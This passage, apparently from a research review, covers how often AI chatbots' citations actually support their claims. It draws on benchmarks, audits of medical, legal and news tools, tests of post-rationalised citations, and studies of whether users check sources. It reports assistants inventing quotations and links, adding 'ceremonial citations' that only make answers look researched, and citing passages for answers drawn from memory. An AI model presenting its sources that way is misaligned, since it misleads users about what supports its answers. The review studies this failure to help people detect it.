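Opus 5 also wrote longer claims, which need more evidence. More than half of its quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But length explains only part of the gap. Among claims under 25 words, the quotations fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

### Searching the same pages again

Much of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the models had already received. For claims that fell short only because of an added detail, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search those sections again and copy out the missing words. For 316 of Opus 5's 345 such claims, it returned text that passed the program's search. Adding the 244 claims that already had full support brings the total to 560 of 658, or 85.1%.

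The 85.1% figure is probably a little high, because the program confirmed that the new words were in the guideline, but only the searching model judged whether they filled the gap. Even so, the rise from 37.1% shows that the first figure was low mostly because of which quotations were chosen, so it does not mean that Opus 5 invented 63% of its claims.

Part of the problem was that the instructions asked for a "short" passage, and several models evidently followed this closely. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, quotations became about 27% longer, and the share of fully supported claims rose for every model except GPT-4.1 mini, which cited less. The share reached 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Anyone who writes their own instructions can make the same change.

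The new wording may have helped Opus 5 less than it seems. The researchers ran the original test three times, and Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%. Against the average of those runs, the new wording added about 13 points instead of 17. The results also depend on which model is the judge. Grok 4.3, the stricter judge, accepted 29.6% of Opus 5's quoted claims and 64.1% of GPT-5.4's, while DeepSeek V4 Flash accepted 37.8% and 76.9%. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand, and their labels matched DeepSeek V4 Flash's on about 90% of them. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is much too large for any of these differences to explain.

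The researchers wrote every question from a guideline that contained the answer. Real questions often have no such guideline, so models would probably do worse on them.

The program's search also accepts an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation if the fragments on either side occur in the source in the same order, so a quotation can pass even when it misrepresents the source. For example, "61% of the exercise group … fell during exercise sessions" would pass against the Harwood passage, and a judge that saw only the quotation would wrongly accept the claim that 61% of the group fell. Ellipses were rare in the study, appearing in at most 2.1% of quotations from each model except GPT-4.1 mini. A cautious developer could still forbid them, and a reader who sees one should open the source.

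A system can also check that passages support its statements before it shows anyone an answer. Qian and colleagues built one that first drafts an answer with citations and uses an entailment classifier to discard any statement that its cited passages don't support. The model then answers the question from each useful passage separately. The classifier checks these statements too, and the program labels each one that passes with the number of the passage it came from. Finally, the model merges the remaining statements from both steps into one readable answer, reusing the labels.

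This method improved citations across five open models and four sets of questions without making the answers less correct. The last step is a weak point because it relies on telling the model to keep the meaning unchanged. If the model merged "61% of the exercise group" and "52% of the usual-care group" into "raised from 52% to 61%", it would reintroduce the error that the earlier steps had removed.

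### Audits of medical and legal tools

Controlled tests use a known set of documents, while a public chatbot or search tool may cite anything on the web. Several teams have audited these tools, but they counted different things, so their error rates are not comparable.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an automatic audit called SourceCheckup. It splits a model's answer to a medical question into statements, fetches the cited web pages and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one unsupported statement. As with the summaries on Vectara's leaderboard, one bad statement counts against the whole answer. Eswaran and colleagues give the same range as a share of citations, which makes the result sound much worse. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly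 half of answers contained at least one of them. The models tested are now old.

Legal research tools search curated databases of real cases, and some sellers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim with just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or claimed that a source supported something it didn't. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The products have changed since, but this type of error is still relevant because a lawyer who only confirms that a case exists will miss it.

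### Audits of news answers

In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published a test of eight search tools. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tool had to name the article's headline, publisher and date and supply a link. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, according to eWeek.

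Those figures come from a test in which the tools received an excerpt from an article and had to find its source. That is nearly the reverse of citing a source for a claim, so the figures don't show how often citations fail to support a claim. The test is a better guide for someone trying to trace a quotation. The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. Some tools invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites, and a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee a correct citation.

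*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, comes closer to measuring whether citations support the claims they are attached to. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, and collected the answers in late May and early June 2025. Of the 2,709 answers, 31% had a significant problem with sourcing.

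Gemini accounted for most of that total. Its rate was 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. An answer could fail on "sourcing" because its source didn't contain the claim, because it had no links at all, or because it named a source without linking to it. The last two faults occurred mainly in Gemini's answers. The journalists had also asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible, which few ordinary users would do and which gave the assistants another way to fail.

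The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an answer in which Gemini cited a White House page for the claim that new tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items", but the page described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. A reader who searched the page for "fentanyl" and "tariffs" would have found both words and might have stopped there. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about a gesture Elon Musk had allegedly made, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made it. Citing a trial report that doesn't mention falls as evidence that nobody fell would be the same mistake.

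Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called some references "ceremonial citations", meaning links that make an answer look researched but don't support the text. Long lists of links can have the same effect. When asked about the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three of them in its answer.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in the quoted words or their attribution, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third. A program that searched the cited articles for the exact words would have caught all three. It would have missed an error by ChatGPT, which correctly quoted a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" but attributed it to President Zelensky.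 A reader who finds a quotation in the source should therefore also check who said it.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own content in December 2024. Over the six months or so between the tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any type fell from 51% to 37%. Sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The comparison is rough because the first test used some paid versions and the second used only free ones. Press coverage still relied on the 2025 results the following summer, for instance in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). All four assistants have changed since the test, so the rates for individual products are out of date.

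### Audits of general chatbots

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, rated 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave for 30 questions in July 2025. They scored each reference from 1 to 4 on five criteria, including accuracy. ChatGPT (3.25), Claude (3.23) and Gemini (3.19) had the highest average accuracy scores, and Qwen (2.27) had the lowest. One researcher did the rating in consultation with the other. The models were already dated when the study appeared.

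The researchers' accuracy score rates the reference itself, so a page could get the top score and still not support the sentence that cites it. Qwen scored lowest for accuracy but second-highest for authority, meaning the expertise of the source. This may be because references that didn't exist or wouldn't open received the minimum accuracy score, but the researchers still judged their authority from details such as the publisher's name. A citation can therefore name a respected publisher even when the page doesn't exist or won't open.

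The number of references is no better as a guide. Claude gave exactly ten in every repeated trial, whatever the question, and Ouyang and Narechania think the number was a fixed setting.

The best recent evidence on whether citations support the claims they are attached to comes from *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 171,264 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek conversations donated by 613 people. They also sent 1,000 of the users' questions directly to 2026 models from the same four companies. Because the records included the search results, the researchers could also look for support in pages that a chatbot had retrieved but not cited.

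They split the answers into claims and used language models to check each claim against the pages. In a sample, these verdicts matched human judgement 93% of the time. Each range in the table covers different chatbots and both parts of the study.

| Where the researchers found support for a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| In the citation immediately after it | 30–46% |
| Only in pages that the chatbot retrieved but didn't cite (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) | 14–53% |
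| In none of the cited or retrieved pages | 15–20% or more |

Most of the remaining claims were supported by a citation elsewhere in the same answer. Someone who opened only the nearest link would fail to confirm more than half of the claims. Invented links were a smaller problem, at 1–2% of citations.

Misplaced and missing citations make an answer look worse than it is. In the study's ratings of factual accuracy, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 out of 5 when the nearest citation supported them, 3.35 when another citation did, 3.33 when only an uncited page did, and 2.84 when none of the pages did. Small, old models gave these ratings, so the order is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

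When the nearest citation doesn't support a claim, it is therefore worth checking the answer's other links, and then searching directly for the missing detail, before rejecting the claim. For the Harwood claim about a national recommendation, the reader would look for a guideline from the body that issues such recommendations. If the guideline exists, the reader can cite it instead of the trial. If the reader finds no guideline through the links or the search, the claim belongs to the least accurate group, and the reader should leave it out of the decision about the sessions.

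## Checking whether the answer came from the source it cites

If a model writes "The Harwood trial randomised 412 adults" and the passage it cites gives the same number, the passage confirms the claim but doesn't show that the model took the number from there. If the trial report was in its training data, the model could have produced 412 from memory and then cited a passage that gives the same number. Researchers call such a citation post-rationalised.

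The term comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, who separate two properties of a citation. It is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the model received that document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. (Many other papers use "faithful" to mean only "supported".)

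In one example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. One document gives Berlin as the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites the first document may have taken the answer from that document or from its training, and the output is the same in both cases.

### How a citation can be separate from the answer

Some systems write the answer first and then run a second search for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations can't reflect how the system produced the answer. In other systems, the model writes the citations along with the answer, so the citations can reflect that process but aren't guaranteed to.

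In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which cites as it writes. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured which copies made the model more or less likely to add a citation.

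Early layers of the model detected that the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and later layers used this match to determine whether to produce a citation. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. So a citation can come from fairly shallow name matching that runs alongside the process producing the answer. Amplifying the parts of the model involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely changed the answers. Larger models may work differently.

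### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, Cohere's model for answering from documents. They gave it real search-engine questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it.

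When an answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if that document was a random one, 55% if the model had already cited the document for something else, and 57% if the document was relevant but previously uncited.

The 57% is the share of trials in which planting a phrase in a document led the model to cite it, although the paper's abstract presents the figure as a share of citations. Ordinary documents contain no planted phrases, so the figure doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

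Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

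Citations moved to the altered passage 14.0% and 14.8% of the time on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third Wikipedia set, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are lower than Command R+'s partly because they count every answer, including those that didn't repeat the planted phrase.

The control run mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited all of these somewhere in the new answer without the planted words and 79–90% of them with the planted words, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

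Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. Two were indistinguishable from it, and the third was three percentage points worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about seven points, but it might have missed a smaller one. The agents also had to use passages chosen for them, so the result doesn't cover what happens when they run their own searches.

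The test shows how easily wording can change which passage a model cites, but not where the answer came from. Even when the citation moves, the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article about him, rather than from memory, and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

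### Changing a value and asking again

The substitution test addresses the origin of the answer more directly. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, apply it in four steps:

1. Find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the same question again with the altered passages.
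4. See which value the new answer contains.

Someone could change the number of participants in the Harwood trial from 412 to 437 in the source, then ask again in a new conversation so the model can't see its earlier answer.

| New answer | Where the number probably came from |
|---|---|
| 437 adults | The passage |
| 412 adults | The model's memory |
| 437 adults, with a note that the figure looks wrong and should be 412 | The passage, although the model also had 412 in memory |
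| Some other number, or none | Undetermined |

After a number in a passage is changed for this test, the original must not appear anywhere else in the text given to the model. If the report's title were "Supervised exercise in 412 adults", a model could copy 412 from there and seem to be using memory. It could also get 412 by adding two groups of 206 given in another passage. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of passages but not their titles. Correcting this lowered the measured rate of answering from memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

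The test can't be used on the claim about a national recommendation, because the passage contains nothing to change. It is useful mainly for claims that have already passed a check for support.

### How often the old value comes back

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on six open models with questions answered from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of claims that came from memory, leaving out undetermined cases. The columns show how far the researchers moved the values, most of which were dates.

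| Model | 2–5 years | 18–40 years | 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | – | 1.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 6.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 8.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 15.7% | – |

The middle column gives the headline range of 1.2% to 15.7%. The four larger Qwen and Llama models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't tell where a claim came from by checking whether it has a citation.

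The rate rises with the size of the change because a model is more likely to reject an implausible value. If someone changed 412 participants to 41,200, a model that still answered 412 might have used the original passage the first time. Abbas and colleagues accept that the test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence, and think the smallest changes come closest to measuring what they want to know. On that basis, the best estimates are 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models they tested with those changes.

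Qwen2.5-14B often flagged the changes. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year from the passages, 2029, but added that the dates looked wrong. About a quarter of its answers gave both values and disputed the source. The researchers count these as answers from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Newer models are also more likely to adopt a false value when it is plausible. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, put false values into web search results and tested 14 models. On average, the models adopted 68.0% of plausible false values, 36.9% of implausible ones and 12.6% of completely unrelated ones, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the plausible values, but only 33–40% of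 them when they could answer correctly without searching. This suggests that frontier models could return the old value more often than the small models that Abbas and colleagues tested, although the other answers didn't all come from memory, since a model can also decline to answer or report a conflict.

How much of the document is changed also matters. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced all the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia extracts with invented ones. With nothing familiar in the text, models seldom gave memorised values, and only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real-world value. Someone testing the Harwood answer should therefore keep the trial's name and change only the number.

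The test should also use the model's normal instructions. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), eight models told to answer only from a document gave the document's false value 95–99% of the time. A test with that instruction would find almost no answers from memory, even if the model often answered from memory under its normal instructions.

Asking the model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for the test. Jeripity Venkata compared the explanations a model gave when it accepted a false document under one instruction and rejected it under another. The explanations for these opposite conclusions were nearly as similar as explanations for the same conclusion. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as an amateur astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar, but it accepted a document's false description of him as a politician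 the first time and rejected it the second.

### Why the entailment checkers failed

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify claims that a model had made from memory, using an entailment classifier. It did no better than chance on any of the six models, and three other classifiers were no more useful. They call the cause structural because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the answer will pass a check for agreement.

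In ordinary use, a checker that compares an answer with its cited passage can't detect whether the model used the passage or its memory. If the answer and the passage both give the figure 412, the checker receives the same two texts either way, so it has to return the same score, however good it is.

But the experiment tested something else, because the classifier read the edited passages. In the Harwood example, it would have compared "412 adults", which the model produced from memory, with a passage that gives 437. The cited source would contradict the claim, so a good checker should flag it.

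The cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 cited claims that Qwen2.5-7B made from memory, compared with 96.5% of those it made from context. Searching the cited passage for the value would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.98. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.532 on the same passages, and it gave the contradicted claims a higher average support score (0.329) than the others (0.214).

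The experiment shows that these classifiers missed changed values, a weakness that a better checker might not share. Agreement between claim and citation can't explain the result, because the two disagreed. Claims that did match their passages also got low scores, which suggests that the classifiers were poorly suited to the material.

One possible reason is that the claims from memory were usually true, while those from the edited passages were often absurd, for example that the first iPhone went on sale in 1967. A checker influenced by general knowledge would tend to favour the true claim even when the passage contradicted it.

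Large models used as judges show some bias of this kind. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when judging answers that conflicted with that knowledge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) compared Kimi K3's scores with human scores for how closely texts followed their data. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 scored texts 0.35 points higher than people did when the data were true and 0.16 points higher when the data had been altered. Small entailment classifiers may not behave the same way, so this explanation remains a guess.

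A reader should compare numbers and dates directly with the source as well as using an entailment score, although the model could still have produced a matching figure from memory.

Abbas and colleagues had more success by comparing the probabilities a model gave a value with and without the passages. The comparison reached an average AUROC of 0.79, but was too inaccurate for flagging individual claims. It mostly detected whether the model already had the value in memory, and a model can have a value in memory without using it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the edited passage on 191 of them.

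A reader can do a rough version of this check by asking the question in a new conversation with no documents and web search off. If the model can't produce 412, it probably took the number from the passage. Among the claims for which Qwen2.5-7B couldn't produce the value unaided, only 2.9% came from memory. If the model does produce 412, the reader still can't tell whether the number came from memory or the passage.

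### When the origin matters

Someone who has found 412 in a trustworthy trial report may reasonably not care how the model got the number, because the report is equally good evidence either way. People also look up references for things they already know, which is fine if the reference supports the statement. For a single claim that the reader has checked, the objection seems right, and the substitution test would add little.

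Where an answer came from matters more for claims the reader hasn't checked, especially when the documents are newer than the model's training data. Suppose a hospital's system retrieves the corrected Harwood report, which gives stair-climbing figures of 57% and 55%. The model was trained on the preprint and answers with the preprint's figures, 61% and 52%, but cites the corrected report. A reader who checks those percentages will see the mistake. A reader who checks only the number of participants, which is 412 in both versions, will find it supported and may wrongly assume the rest of the answer also came from the corrected report.

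A system may do well in trials on familiar documents because the model learned their contents in training, then give outdated answers once the documents are updated. Anyone setting up such a system can check for this in advance by running the substitution test on a sample of questions.

Where an answer came from also matters when the reader can't easily judge whether the cited source supports it. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complicated and reading them correctly may take expertise. A reader who can't follow a court judgment may take the citation as a sign that the model worked from the judgment. If the citation is post-rationalised, that trust is misplaced, even if the judgment supports the claim.

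Citations added after an answer is written can make the evidence look more one-sided than it is. Suppose a search returns ten pages about the Harwood trial, of which three report no falls and seven report eleven falls. If the model produces "Nobody fell" from memory and then cites only the three pages that agree, the reader sees three sources and no disagreement. The model's memory doesn't count as a fourth source, because its training data may have included the same pages. A reader who wants to use the number of sources as evidence should run a separate search and include the pages that disagree.

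## What people do with sources, warnings and explanations

A citation or a warning helps only if someone acts on it. To find out whether people do, researchers have asked them, recorded what they click, and given them answers with planted errors. The results can look contradictory, mostly because the methods measure different things.

### What people report and what they click

Most people who use chatbots say they sometimes check the answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common ways of checking were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and reading what others had written on the subject. Most respondents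 (81%) recalled getting at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days.

Browsing records suggest much less checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used records from March 2025 for 900 American adults who had installed tracking software. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a machine-written summary with links to its sources. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to result pages with an AI Overview.

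A small study by Ouyang and Narechania, in which 12 undergraduates used nine chatbots, gave figures in between. Rates of hovering over references and clicking on them were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

The survey and the browsing records can both be right, because the survey's 94.7% is a share of people and the records' 1% is a share of visits. Someone who opens a source for one answer in a hundred does verify some of the time. If every visit had a 1% chance of a click, about 63% of people would click at least once in 100 visits (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

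The studies also counted different actions as checking. In the survey, asking a friend counted. The browsing study counted a click on a source only if the next page someone opened was among the first three links in the summary. It missed anyone who checked by running another search or opening an ordinary result. People opened an ordinary result on 8% of pages with a summary. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the team collected the results pages in April, weeks after the searches, so some summaries may have changed by then.

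Page layout affects clicks too. On a phone, Google may show no sources until the user asks for more. In an essay-writing experiment, *Seeing to Think?* (2026), participants clicked more when they had to open a badge to see a source. But their essays averaged between 5.4 and 5.5 citations under all four layouts, so more clicking doesn't always mean more use of the sources.

People also behave differently when someone is watching. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first had 16 people think aloud while they used ChatGPT, then ran an online experiment with 308 others. The rate of clicking on sources was 63.8% in the first study and 25.8% in the second. The tasks also differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study knew they were in a study and had to judge whether each answer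 was accurate, which probably encouraged them to open references. But some questions, such as why leaves change colour, may have seemed too familiar to need checking.

The 1% figure is the closest of these to ordinary behaviour, but it covers every kind of search, including many that nobody would bother to check. None of the studies shows how often people check an answer before making a decision such as whether to have knee surgery.

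Browsing records also can't show whether the summaries cause people to read less. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one, but the two kinds of page answered different searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the cause by using a browser extension to hide the summaries from a randomly chosen group of their 1,065 participants for two weeks. On searches that would normally produce a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a drop of 38%. An article on ProMarket about the same experiment reports a drop of 39.8%. Hiding the summaries made no difference to how satisfied people were with their searches.

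Those clicks may not have been attempts to check anything. But someone who reads the Harwood report to find the stair-climbing figures may also notice that eleven people fell, and a reader who relies on a summary instead of opening the report loses that chance.

### Who checks, and which answers

Checking a few answers would work well if people chose the incorrect ones to check. To see whether they do, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that had already answered three correctly and three incorrectly. A button below the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

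Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether someone opened other pages. Whether people checked depended mainly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

Many participants described themselves as more selective than that. When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because some people consulted other AI tools instead of websites. A feeling that an answer is wrong seems to be a poor guide to what needs checking. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, and so rejected right answers as well as wrong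 ones. It is safer to choose which claims to check by how much they matter to the decision.

Opening more websites didn't make participants more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which popular sources tended to mislead. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many pages name Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study. The chatbot also answered elephants, so someone who checked its answer against one of those pages would have found it confirmed.

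People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall. But they weren't more accurate on the questions where they used those tools most, so the tools may not have been the reason.

The experiment also tested the effect of a friendly tone. Half the participants used a chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and included emojis, while the other half got the same facts in a neutral style. The tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the friendly version.

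A friendly tone may make people agree with answers more often, whether the answers are right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues treat the effect as a danger specific to wrong answers, but the evidence for that is weak, because the effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and only narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The friendly tone had no significant effect on accuracy.

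The share of people who checked every answer is probably higher in this study than in ordinary use. A search button was always in view, participants earned a small bonus for accuracy, and many people had dropped out when they learned they would have to install a tracker.

### Confidence labels and source icons

Reading a label beneath an answer takes less effort than checking a source, and people say they want such labels. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice.

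The team then tested several kinds of label on 5,151 American adults in June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions had a wrong answer, which was to water the plant every day, to multiply force by mass instead of dividing, or to start labetalol at 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

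Some screenshots had a label reading high or low confidence, and others had the same message in a more prominent speech bubble. A third version gave a percentage, either 85% or 30%. Others had source icons, either alone or with an answer worded to convey high or low confidence. A control group saw only the answer. The researchers assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right.

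The table gives the main effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Comparison (higher-rated version first) | What people rated | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers | Accuracy | 0.16 |
| Confidence label and percentage | Trust | 0.13 |
| Source icons and percentage | Trust | 0.16 |
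| Source icons with confidence wording, and speech bubble | Whether there was enough information to judge | 0.14 |
| Gardening and medical answers | Trust | 0.25 |
| Right and wrong answers, after people learned which they had seen | Trust | 1.94 |

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. No type of label differed reliably from another in its effect on these ratings.

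The confidence level had a small effect. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Even with a low-confidence warning, which some people saw as a figure of just 30%, the average rating was well above the middle of the scale. The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers, so a "high confidence" label on a wrong answer made it more believable. Such labels can help only if the scores behind them are well calibrated.

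People may also misunderstand what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, who took it to mean different things: the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If the Harwood answer were labelled "85% confident", these users would draw different conclusions about the claim that nobody fell.

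People trusted the medical answers less than the others and rated them as less accurate. But among people who saw a confidence indicator, the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was not detectably larger for the medical question. Few members of the public could know the right dose of labetalol, and a confidence indicator doesn't tell them what it is.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer detectably affected trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by an average of 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. Trust also fell further on average after a high-confidence answer than after a low-confidence one. But a reader deciding whether to arrange exercise sessions has no researcher to tell them the right answer, and may have only their first impression to go on.

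Participants saw screenshots and could not open the source icons, so the experiment tested only how people react to seeing sources. It also measured their opinions about someone else's question, which are weak evidence of what they would do about their own medicine.

### Sources and explanations beside wrong answers

In an online experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 participants each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

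| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so Theta's errors often matched what participants already believed.

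Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten percentage points. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of that reduction. Chatbots usually give both sources and explanations, so sources probably protect their users less than the third row suggests.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

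Links also made people more confident in their own answers when Theta was wrong, although most of those answers were wrong too. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 without links and 5.43 with them. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links. The links in this experiment were all real and relevant, and most led to accurate information. Audits of real chatbots have found citations that are misplaced or don't support the answer. Such citations would probably help people less and might raise their confidence just as much.

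People were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it. In one example, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations had a contradiction of this kind. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the wrong explanation was consistent. Comparing an answer's numbers with its conclusion takes a few seconds and requires no sources.

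### Documents, passages and explanations

Many people never open a source, so experiments like Kim's can't easily show which kind of help works best for those who do. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested this by asking 162 people to judge whether answers extracted from documents were correct. They left out results for articles where a participant had hardly opened the help, and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to use it.

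The documents were three articles about threatened animals, written for the general public. For each article, participants judged the answers to five questions about the study it described: where the study took place, what technology the researchers used, what threatened the animal, what the study found and what its authors recommended. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The experimenters had asked a model to write plausible errors, then edited them to match the style of the correct answers.

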